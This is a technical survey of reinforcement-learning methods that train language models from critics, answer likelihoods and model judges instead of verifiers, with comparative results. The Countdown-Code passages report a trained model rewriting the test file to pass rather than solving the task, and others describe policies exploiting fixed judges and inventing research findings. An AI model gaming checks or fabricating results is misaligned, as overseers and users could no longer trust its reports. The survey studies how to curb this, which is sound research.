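The match with RLVR also depended on help that a developer without a verifier wouldn't have. Bou and colleagues reported each method's best held-out score from the whole run, so a verifier chose the checkpoint. They trained RAL longer than the baselines. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code demonstrations, and a program removed the incorrect ones. The critic's prompt for multiplication also stated that the expert's answer was the exact product.

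Bou and colleagues did not run RARO on their tasks, but their results suggest that critic size could explain part of RARO's gap to RLVR, because RARO uses the same model as policy and critic, so the critic can't be larger than the policy. But RARO's critic reasons before giving its verdict, which should help a small critic on problems that need calculation. Running RARO on DeepMath with a larger, separate critic would show how much size matters.

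### RAL on writing that no program can check

RAL's two writing tasks are closer to the problem critics are meant to solve. In one, an 8B policy had to write a plausible research abstract without being given a subject. All 5,000 expert abstracts were biomedical. With a 14B critic, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical too. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its original level.

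For comparison, Bou and colleagues used a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that the real abstracts were biomedical and had to pick the real one from a pair. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Continuing to train the critic probably prevented this kind of collapse, though the fixed judge also differed in other ways, such as comparing pairs rather than judging single answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues tested the effect more directly by freezing a critic they had trained. After about 300 steps, their policy was writing far longer responses than its teacher.

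In the other task, a policy with 32 billion parameters wrote abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Its critic had 235 billion parameters. Five language models then saw each generated abstract next to the real one and tried to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly 35% of the time when the policy had been trained with RAL, and at most 4% of the time when the abstracts came from the untrained policy, the SFT policy or any of three frontier models.

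Evaluators who had or were pursuing biomedical PhDs chose wrongly 55% of the time, about what guessing would give. The figure was already 44% for the untrained policy. The 55% is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the evidence that RAL made the abstracts more convincing to people is weak.

An abstract can also resemble a real one without being good. The policy is given only a title, so it has to invent the research. One abstract that fooled all five models described preliminary mouse experiments in which a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed the leading drug candidate. The critic rewards invented findings like these because real abstracts report preliminary findings and it has no laboratory records to check against. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the critic. Anyone training a model to write financial analysis would similarly need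 to give the underlying accounts to both.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

If the demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, the critic can assess that too. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called R-AIRL:

1. The policy writes eight traces and answers for each question.
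2. A program sorts the critic's training data. The positive set contains the experts' traces and any policy traces that reach the expert's final answer. The negative set contains the other policy traces and corrupted copies of the experts' traces.
3. The critic learns to estimate the probability D that a trace belongs to the positive set, given the text up to a particular token.
4. Each probability becomes a reward, log(D ÷ (1 − D)). A probability of 0.5 gives 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.2 gives −1.4.
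5. The rewards are averaged over the trace, and GRPO compares the average with those of the other traces for the same question.

A program corrupts arithmetic traces by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and general exam questions, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible reasoning that led to each wrong option. The negative set therefore includes text in the expert's style and the positive set includes text in the policy's style, which makes it harder for the critic to rely on style alone.

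The critic can score only the last token (a sparse reward), every 15th token (interval) or every token (dense). Each unscored token takes the reward of the next scored one. For example, a 60-token trace that goes wrong halfway might get probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 at tokens 15, 30, 45 and 60. With log-odds as the reward, the interval reward averages about 0.41 over the trace, while the sparse reward is −1.39 because it uses only the last score.

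Every token in a trace gets the same advantage whichever option the developer chooses, so denser rewards can't reinforce the good half of this trace while discouraging the bad half. They change only how the trace compares with the others in its group. Sparse rewards also gave the most stable training.

The next table compares the sparse version with SFT on the same demonstrations and with reinforcement learning from an answer checker. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason uses medical exam questions.

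| Benchmark | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
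| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL did better than SFT in seven of the nine settings and worse with Llama on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. Only the GSM8K gains are large. The other four are below two points, and each score has an uncertainty of about two points. GSM8K is also the only dataset with human-written demonstrations, and Ren and colleagues found that SFT on short human solutions can make a model worse. Part of R-AIRL's gain on GSM8K may therefore come from SFT doing badly.

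### When the critic's data contain a verifier

Fanconi and colleagues say R-AIRL works without an external verifier. But the sorting in step 2 compares the policy's final answer with the expert's, as an answer checker would.

In an ablation on GSM8K, a 3B model scored 56% when trained with the sorting and 31% when the critic treated all expert traces as positive and all policy traces as negative. Adding corrupted traces hardly changed accuracy (56–58%), although it made the critic better at telling correct traces from incorrect ones.

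A developer who can sort traces this way could use the comparison directly as the reward, which gave higher accuracy in all nine settings. They would choose R-AIRL for its trained critic, which can also rank answers and help locate errors. The sorting would not work for essays or poems.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, use a verifier more openly. Their critic learns token-level rewards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to mathematics and coding problems. A verifier moves the policy's correct solutions into the expert set, and failed ones get a weight:

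weight = exp(reward) ÷ probability that the policy writes the solution

If two failed solutions have the same reward, the one that the policy generates half as often counts twice as much. This weighting corrects for sampling from the current policy instead of the best policy for the current reward. RARO does not make this correction.

In the main experiments, the policy's reward combined the verifier's result with a small contribution from the critic. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.6% with both and 38.4% with the verifier alone. For Qwen2.5-3B, the averages were 33.5% and 31.7%.

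Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on the critic's reward alone, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 46.0% to 59.6%. This run may still have depended on a verifier, because their published algorithm uses one to prepare the critic's data.

### Adding demonstrations to a verifier

Sometimes a verifier exists but misses part of what matters. A patch can pass every unit test and still be hard to review because it rewrites the whole program. For such tasks, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with a critic in a method called VARL:

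reward = verifier's result (0 or 1) × D

Here D is the critic's probability that a demonstrator wrote the output. A correct output earns D, for example 0.8 if the critic rates it as likely to be a demonstrator's and 0.1 if it doesn't, while a wrong output earns zero. If the reward used the logarithm of D instead, correct outputs would earn less than wrong ones, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative.

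On a set of programming bugs with human fixes, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. The RLVR model tended to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to, while VARL's changes were about as small as the human fixes. Training on the critic's score alone also produced small changes but did not improve accuracy. The model learned what a human fix looks like from the demonstrations and learned to fix the bug from the unit tests.

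Demonstrations can also help when the verifier has a loophole. On Countdown-Code, the RLVR model learned to rewrite the test file instead of solving the puzzle. The rate of cheating stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

Cheating did increase briefly early in VARL's training. Damani and colleagues think that the critic then began to use it to identify the policy's solutions, much like the excess of ominous stories in the earlier example. Multiplying the two scores is important because a cheating solution passes the altered test. Adding them would still give it at least 1, while multiplying them brings its reward close to zero once the critic detects the cheating. One in ten demonstrations also cheated. In theory, a critic should not penalise cheating that is as frequent as in the demonstrations, so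 they still need checking for behaviour that the policy should not learn.

The third task was story writing, where the "verifier" was a language model that compared the policy's story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the comparison alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. The critic received a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. When it was given the full text instead, it relied on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training. Similar descriptions might help a critic that judges long reports.

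Damani and colleagues also tried the critic alone on Countdown-Code and saw no meaningful gain in accuracy, whereas RAL matched RLVR on its version of the task. RAL used larger critics and demonstrations without cheating, and it gave the critic only the expression and whether the test file had changed. Critic size can't explain the whole difference, because RAL did much better than SFT even with a critic no larger than the policy. So whether a critic can improve accuracy seems to depend a good deal on how easily it can find and check the relevant information.

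### Choosing a critic

| Method | What the critic reads | What it outputs | Expert reasoning needed? | Role of a verifier in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Two answers | A choice or a tie | No | None |
| RAL | One answer | A probability | No | None |
| GAD | One answer, after training on pairs | A score | No | None |
| R-AIRL | One trace and answer | One or more scores | Yes | Sorts the critic's data |
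| rePIRL | One trace and answer | A score for each token | Yes | Sorts the critic's data and usually adds to the reward |
| VARL | One answer, or a description of it | A probability | No | Multiplies the critic's score |

If a verifier checks everything that matters, RLVR is simpler and usually at least as accurate as any of these methods. If it checks only some of what matters, VARL is the natural choice, with demonstrations that show the qualities the verifier misses. R-AIRL and rePIRL suit developers who have examples of expert reasoning, have answers that a program can compare, and want a critic they can reuse after training.

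Without a verifier, the choice is mainly between RARO and RAL. RARO needs only one model in memory, and its critic can reason before it judges an answer. RAL is worth trying when there is enough compute for a critic several times larger than the policy, especially if a good critic could recognise a strong answer without much reasoning. GAD is a reasonable option when the demonstrations are conversational answers from a stronger model, but it would need testing on reasoning tasks before being used for them.

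## Rewarding reasoning that makes the demonstrated answer likely

With a likelihood reward, the policy writes a reasoning trace, and the reward depends on the probability that the policy then gives the demonstrated answer. This method needs neither preference pairs nor a critic. Training a critic takes extra computation, and its judgments can drift in ways that are hard to notice.

### How the reward works

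Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe one of the simplest versions, VeriFree. A training step works like this:

1. The policy reads a question and writes several traces, stopping each one where the answer would begin.
2. A script appends the demonstrated answer to each trace.
3. The policy processes the combined text once, which gives a probability for every token of the answer. The product of these probabilities is the trace's reward.
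4. The update makes traces with above-average rewards more likely. It also trains the policy to give the demonstrated answer after each trace, with more weight on traces that earned more.

The third step takes little compute because the policy only has to process the answer, not generate it. The tokenizer can merge the last character of the marker that precedes the answer with the text that follows. When Zhou and colleagues cut the trace at that character, training became unstable, so they cut it one character earlier.

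Suppose the demonstrated answer is 14. The policy gives 14 a probability of 0.60 after one trace and 0.15 after another. VeriFree uses these probabilities as rewards and subtracts from each the average reward of the other traces, so the advantages are +0.45 and −0.45. The update makes the first trace more likely, without the policy writing an answer or a program checking one.

RLVR would give a noisier signal here because it samples one answer after each trace. The first answer is right and the second wrong with probability 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51. In 43% of cases, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the traces get equal rewards and the policy learns nothing. In the other 6%, the worse trace gets the higher reward.

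### Why VeriFree matches exact-match RLVR

Suppose that only one string counts as correct, and write a′ for an answer the policy might sample. RLVR gives a reward of 1 if a′ is identical to the demonstrated answer a, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed trace z, the expected reward is

Σ_a′ p(a′ | q, z) × [1 if a′ = a, otherwise 0] = p(a | q, z)

because every other term in the sum is zero. The right-hand side is VeriFree's reward. Averaging over the traces that the policy writes gives

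E_z[p(a | q, z)] = Σ_z p(z | q) × p(a | q, z) = p(a | q)

So the two methods have the same expected reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that the methods' gradients are also equal on average, and that VeriFree's gradient varies at most as much as the other method's from sample to sample, because VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

The last expression is the sum over all traces, which VeriFree increases without having to compute it, since that would be infeasible. In the toy case with three traces, the average reward is 0.156. One trace has a reward of 0.9, but the policy generates it only 10% of the time, and the update can reinforce it only when the policy generates it.

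The proof covers only strict string matching. A good mathematics checker accepts both 8/5 and 1.6, but VeriFree gives credit only for whichever form the dataset uses.

### The lower bound behind the log-probability reward

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the logarithm of the same sum. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

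log p(a | q) = log E_z[p(a | q, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(a | q, z)]

Raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the quantity the developer wants to increase, which justifies using log p(a | q, z) as the reward. The paper's method is called JEPO.

The two sides are equal only if the answer is equally likely after every trace. If the policy writes the traces in the 0.60 and 0.15 example equally often, the left side is log 0.375 = −0.98 and the right side is −1.20. In the three-trace case, the values are −1.86 and −3.26. This second gap is large because the answer has a probability of only 0.01 after the policy's most common trace, which pulls down the average of the logarithms.

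Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities from n traces before taking the logarithm. As n grows, the bound approaches log p(a | q). A trace's advantage is how much including it raises the logarithm of the average. In the two-trace example, this gives log 0.375 − log 0.15 = +0.92 for the better trace and log 0.375 − log 0.60 = −0.47 for the worse one. With the simpler bound, the advantages would be +1.39 and −1.39. The tighter bound therefore rewards a useful trace more than it penalizes a useless one.

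The gradient of the simpler bound has two parts:

log p(a | q, z) × ∇log p(z | q) + ∇log p(a | q, z)

The first part is reinforcement learning on the trace. The second is SFT on the demonstrated answer, conditioned on the policy's own trace. Without a trace, only ordinary SFT would remain.

VeriFree also has both parts, but it multiplies the second by p(a | q, z), which matters when a trace goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. JEPO's second term still trains the policy to answer 6, which they hypothesize could teach it to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree trains the policy toward 6 only weakly, because 6 is unlikely after that trace. Tang and colleagues gave JEPO's second term a weight of at most 0.01 for short answers but about 1 for longer ones, so any such harm should be greatest with long answers.

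### Why long answers need a different formula

If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8^200, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A better trace might raise each token's probability to 0.82, which makes the answer about 140 times as likely, at 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Used as rewards, both probabilities are too close to zero to change the policy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would rescale them, but the trace that makes the answer most likely would then get nearly all the credit. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only answers of fewer than seven tokens.

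Other formulas give usable numbers. The log-probabilities of the two answers are −44.6 and −39.7, and their average token probabilities are 0.80 and 0.82. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas and adds three of its own: the geometric mean, and two weighted sums that emphasise tokens that are hard for the model to predict without reasoning.

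The reward formula also determines which tokens matter most. For example, a ten-token answer might have nine filler words with a probability of 0.95 each and one decisive word with a probability of 0.1. One trace solves the problem and raises the decisive word's probability to 0.9, while another only raises the filler words' probabilities to 1. The table shows how many times larger the increase in reward is for the first trace, where p₀ is a token's probability without any reasoning.

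| How the reward combines token probabilities | Method | Gain from solving ÷ gain from filler |
|---|---|---|
| Product | VeriFree | 14 |
| Sum of logarithms | JEPO, simpler bound | 4.8 |
| Average | RLPR | 1.8 |
| Geometric mean | Native Reasoning Training | 5.2 |
| Sum weighted by 1/p₀ | Native Reasoning Training | 17 |
| Sum weighted by −log p₀ | Native Reasoning Training | 80 |

The average of the token probabilities puts the least emphasis on the decisive word, but it is also the least sensitive to an unexpected synonym. Yu and colleagues compare token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. The weighted sums are instead too sensitive to unusual wording, because they give large weights to tokens that are hard to predict, whether the token holds the answer or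 the expert chose an unusual word.

Tang and colleagues report that JEPO worked poorly on mathematical proofs when they averaged the log-probability over the answer's length. They kept the full log-probability and rescaled the advantages instead.

Gurung and Lapata's 2025 work on story generation also uses log-probabilities for long texts. Tang and colleagues describe it as using the log-probability of a reference text as the reward, with no SFT-like term for the text itself. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that makes the reference text more likely, but does not directly train the model to write it.

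### Results with short and long answers

Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3-8B-Base on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.0% to 38.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Training with a 1.5B model as the verifier gave 65.9% and 37.1%, respectively. With a 1.7B policy, the two methods scored about the same on MMLU-Pro. VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier model and didn't need to keep one in memory, although it still uses short demonstrated answers as an answer key.

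Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. RLPR raised its average over seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for RLVR with a rule-based checker and 49.4% for their own run of VeriFree. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLPR raised the average from 35.6% to 42.3%, compared with 38.5% for RLVR.

RLPR probably outperforms RLVR partly because RLVR's checker is poor. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics on average but only 35–58% in general science. Yu and colleagues added the probability reward to the checker's reward on mathematical training data, where the checker is better. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems in science problems, but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva, a set of quantitative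 problems.

Two smaller changes each improved RLPR by one to three points. The first subtracts from the reward the average token probability the answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The second drops questions whose traces all earn similar rewards. The subtraction alone would cancel when GRPO compares traces for the same question, so the first change's benefit must come from the cut-off at zero or from how the cut-off interacts with the second change.

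Replacing the average with the "sequence likelihood" did far more harm. Accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. The paper once defines the sequence likelihood as a length-normalised product, which is the geometric mean. Elsewhere it says that the value changes tenfold when one token's probability does, which is true only of the plain product. The drop would be consistent with the problem with long answers if the paper used the plain product, but harder to explain if it used the geometric mean, which worked well for Wang and colleagues.

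They trained three base models on 200,000 general question-answer pairs and reimplemented the earlier methods for comparison. The table gives the mean of nine benchmark scores, recalculated because the printed averages for the two Llama models don't match the individual scores.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.5 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Log-probability (JEPO) | 32.0 | 37.6 | 46.5 |
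| Product (VeriFree) | 33.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Average (RLPR) | 33.6 | 43.7 | 48.8 |
| Geometric mean | 35.4 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| Weighted by 1/p₀ | 36.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Weighted by −log p₀ | 38.2 | 46.3 | 54.5 |

The three earlier rewards did worse than SFT on the smallest model. Of the new rewards, weighting by −log p₀ was best on both Llama models, and the geometric mean was best on Mistral. Much of the gain came from mathematics. With −log p₀ weights, the 8B model scored 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 29.0% after SFT. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, it scored 31.0%, compared with 30.3% after SFT, so reasoning did little to make up for missing knowledge.

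With the averaged reward, the Llama models' traces soon became short and repetitive. Wang and colleagues think that easy tokens gave even trivial traces high rewards. Yu and colleagues did not see this collapse in their runs. The general conversations in Wang and colleagues' data probably had longer answers with more filler, which would make the problem worse.

On held-out problems from the MATH benchmark, JEPO with its tighter bound matched RLVR. On long proofs, JEPO did better than SFT at making the reference proofs likely, but JEPO optimises that likelihood, so the result does not show that the model can write a valid proof.

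### Giving credit for other wordings

Two later rewards also take account of the answer that the policy actually writes. In Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, the policy earns more if the traces that would lead to its answer would also lead to the demonstrated one. With several traces z₁, z₂, … for a question, the reward for an answer a′ is

Σⱼ p(a′ | q, zⱼ) × p(a | q, zⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ p(a′ | q, zⱼ)

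In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the demonstrated answer is "No". Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.60 after one trace and 0.15 after another. The policy might instead write "Quantum physics is not deterministic", with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 after the same traces. The reward for this paraphrase is (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.15) ÷ 0.32 = 0.57. If "Yes" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.70, its reward is 0.18. The paraphrase gets a higher reward than the wrong answer, although neither matches the demonstration.

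Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected reward still equals that of exact-match RLVR. In their experiments with Qwen3 models of 4B and 8B parameters, trained on general questions, training with this reward gave a higher average score over six benchmarks than VeriFree, exact matching, a rule-based checker or a model verifier. Combining it with the rule-based checker did better still. However, it can give partial credit to wrong answers that are close to the correct one. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, the reward was 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost nothing for 94. It also takes more computation, because the policy has to process each distinct answer after each trace.

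*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to RLPR's reward. The policy earns the bonus when its answer is slightly less probable than the demonstrated one, and the largest gap allowed grows with the demonstrated answer's probability. The idea is that two answers with similar probabilities after the same trace probably agree, but a wrong answer can also have a similar probability. For example, if the demonstrated answer is "yes", with a probability of 0.50, and the policy writes "no", with a probability of 0.45, the wrong answer could earn the bonus.

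On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% over six reasoning benchmarks and RLPR averaged 50.0%. Nearly all of that difference came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without it, the averages are 56.9% and 56.7%. Huang and colleagues report larger gains on other tasks, including 12.4 points on coding and 3.4 on writing, where a model judged the results. DARL also assigned higher probability than RLPR to reworded versions of the demonstrated answers, which is more direct evidence that it reduces overfitting to one wording.

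### Rewarding the expert's next step

If the demonstrations include worked steps, the reward can measure progress before the final answer. The supervised reinforcement learning of Deng and colleagues does this by comparing the text of the policy's next step with the expert's, instead of using probabilities. It turns a solution with N steps into N − 1 training examples and gives a badly formatted response a reward of −1.

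Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rarely solved the 1,000 hard problems in the training data, so RLVR had few successes to reinforce and improved the model only slightly. The step reward helped much more, and training with the step reward first and then RLVR gave the best results. Deng and colleagues also report gains in software engineering, where a step is a command that an AI agent runs.

Text similarity is a cruder signal than probability. "The total is 6 apples" and "The total is 7 apples" share 20 of their 21 characters, so the wrong one would earn a reward of 0.95. A correct step worded differently could earn much less. The method is therefore best suited to problems where RLVR almost never succeeds and the expert's steps follow a predictable form.

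### When the probability is a poor guide

The mildest problem is that a trace can earn little reward when it leads to a correct answer in a different form from the demonstrated one. Suppose the demonstrated answer is 8/5, and after a sound trace the policy would write 1.6 with probability 0.9 and 8/5 with probability 0.05. VeriFree's reward is 0.05, and a careless trace that happens to use fractions could earn more. If the demonstrations follow a consistent format, the policy can learn it, which reduces this noise. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the answers to a mathematics dataset, results improved only slightly. That is reassuring for mathematics, but it may not hold for essays, which have far more acceptable wordings.

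Questions with many valid answers are a more serious problem, because the reward can penalize traces that find a correct answer. Suppose the expert's Countdown answer is (1 + 2 + 3) × 4, and the policy's trace finds 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 instead. The policy will almost certainly give its own expression, so the expert's becomes very unlikely and the trace gets almost no reward. An unfinished trace could leave the expert's answer more likely and get a higher reward. This may be why the likelihood reward did so badly on Countdown and poetry in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

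The probabilities can also carry too little information. If a question is far too hard, the answer is unlikely after every trace, and the small differences may reflect wording. If the answer is easy to guess, the trace barely changes its probability. Probabilities from a small model can still be informative. Yu and colleagues had people mark sampled responses as correct or incorrect, and the probabilities from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters separated the two better than a trained verifier with 1.5 billion did. But they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, which excludes many that are too hard or too easy.

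A developer can run a similar test before training by sampling eight traces and answers for each of about 50 questions and asking an expert to mark each answer as good or bad. The developer then pairs each trace that led to a good answer with each trace for the same question that led to a bad one, and counts how often the first has the higher reward. A result near 50% means that the probabilities carry no useful information.

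### Choosing between a likelihood reward and a critic

A likelihood reward makes sense if two experts working separately would give nearly the same short answer and the test above gives a result well over 50%. VeriFree suits answers of a few tokens, while RLPR or one of the weighted rewards is a better starting point for phrases and sentences. If good answers differ in substance, as poems and analysts' reports do, a critic is the better choice, provided it can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

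Short, unique answers can also be checked by plain answer matching, which is worth trying first. The likelihood reward is most useful when matching would reject many correct answers, as in general science.

Training with a critic may give more accurate results even when answers are short. On DeepMath, RARO, which uses a critic, beat the likelihood reward at all three model sizes. The likelihood reward needs less compute, since there is no critic to train and no verdicts to generate. Training on DeepMath with the −log p₀ weights would help show whether a better formula closes the gap.

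## Using preferences from people and model judges

A reward can also come from outside the training loop, either from a reward model fitted to preference pairs or from a language model acting as a judge. By contrast, RARO's critic trains alongside the policy, and a likelihood reward comes from the policy's own probabilities. With a judge, the policy reasons about a question and writes an answer, the judge scores the answer, and the update changes both the reasoning and the answer. This requires questions and a good judge but no demonstrations. Its main weakness is that a fixed judge can't adapt when the policy learns to exploit it.

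### Does thinking lead to answers that judges prefer?

By 2024, researchers knew that prompting a model to think step by step helped with mathematics and logic, but they had found little benefit elsewhere. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested whether training could change that. The method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), repeats these steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct receives 5,000 user requests, with an instruction to write down its thoughts before responding. In the most successful version, the thoughts had to include a draft and an evaluation of it.
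2. The model writes eight outputs for each request, and a program separates the thoughts from the responses.
3. A reward model scores the responses alone.
4. The outputs with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, with their thoughts included.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model starts again with new requests.

Both outputs in a pair contain thoughts, so DPO is much less likely to teach the model to skip them than when the preferred output is an expert's answer without thoughts.

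Some judges favour long responses, so TPO also subtracts a length penalty:

adjusted score = s − ρ × l

Here s is the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds the average for its request, and l is the same measure for its length. With ρ = 0.5, a response that scores one standard deviation above average but is two standard deviations longer than average gets an adjusted score of zero.

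The comparison model was trained the same way but without the thoughts. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each response with a reference response, thinking lowered the untrained model's win rate from 24.9% to 16.4%. TPO was still behind the comparison model after one iteration but reached its best result, 52.5%, after three. The comparison model's best was 48.4%, after four. TPO therefore led by 4.1 points when each model was taken at its best, but by only 2.4 points when both were taken after four iterations. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, TPO had a win rate of 37.3% and the comparison model 33.0%. Both kinds of training made the model worse at mathematics, TPO more so, probably because only 2.2% of the training requests involved mathematics.

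*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports a larger test with GRPO. Most of the models first had SFT on about 6,000 examples, each with a plan and a response written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models then trained on about 7,500 requests from real chatbot users, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses with the plans removed. Each thinking model had a counterpart that went through the same stages without plans. The table gives averages over three chat benchmarks, one of which is scored from −100 to 100.

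| Starting model | Before RL, no thinking | Before RL, thinking | After RL, no thinking | After RL, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with SFT | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with SFT | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with SFT | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with SFT | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
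| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the thinking model led in every row, by between 3.3 and 8.2 points. Most of the improvement didn't depend on thinking, though, since reinforcement learning added at least 14.7 points without it. In the first two rows, the thinking model's lead was larger before reinforcement learning than after, so it may come more from Gemini's examples than from the reward. The last two rows are better evidence that a preference reward can teach useful thinking, because those models had seen none of Gemini's plans and thinking gave them no advantage before training.

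The choice of reward model affected the score more than thinking did. With a weaker reward model, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.8 instead of 35.4, and with a stronger one it scored 39.0. Thinking added about six points in both cases. A developer with a limited budget should probably improve the reward model before collecting examples of planning.

The models seem to use their plans. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B usually wrote plans of about 260 tokens. When Bhaskar and colleagues cut them off at 127 tokens, its score fell to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the model that never planned. Part of that drop could come from interrupting plans midway, which did not happen in training. Planning gave no consistent advantage on MATH500, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% with it and 50.6% without it. These models seem to have learned to outline a response and check it against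 the request more than to solve hard problems.

Language models judged nearly all of these chat results. In a blind test on 50 requests, human readers preferred the thinking model's response to its counterpart's 62% of the time. If readers had no real preference, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the human evidence is encouraging but limited.

### Single scores and comparisons

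A judge that scores one answer at a time needs only one call per rollout, but it has to apply a consistent standard with nothing to compare the answer to. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They used the same requests and judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and changed only how the judge produced the reward. The figures are averages over chat and writing benchmarks.

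| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Win or loss against an answer by GPT-4o | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, using criteria written for the request | 40.1 | 67.1 |

A reference answer and a rubric (a set of written criteria) each added about four points over a plain score. Qwen3-8B ran with thinking mode off, so the results are about rewards, not reasoning. Several benchmarks also compare answers with a reference, which may favour a model trained on such comparisons.

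Huang, Cheng and colleagues propose a method in which the judge scores each answer and writes a critique of it. The policy then uses the critiques to revise its failed attempts. When every attempt at a request has failed, a successful revision replaces one of them in the training group. This raised Qwen3-8B's average to 69.3.

A reference answer from another model isn't always available, and one that is far better or worse than the policy's answers gives little information. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the policy's answers with each other. For each writing request, it picks one rollout at random as the reference, and a judge compares the others with it. A rollout that wins gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. The reference improves along with the policy, and 16 rollouts need only about 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every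 pair.

If the judge ranks answers consistently, the fourth best of 16 rollouts beats 12 of the other 15. Its advantage, averaged over all 15 possible references, is (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = +0.6. A single reference gives a much cruder estimate, and an unusually good or bad one makes nearly all the verdicts the same. Training skips a request when more than 80% of its verdicts agree.

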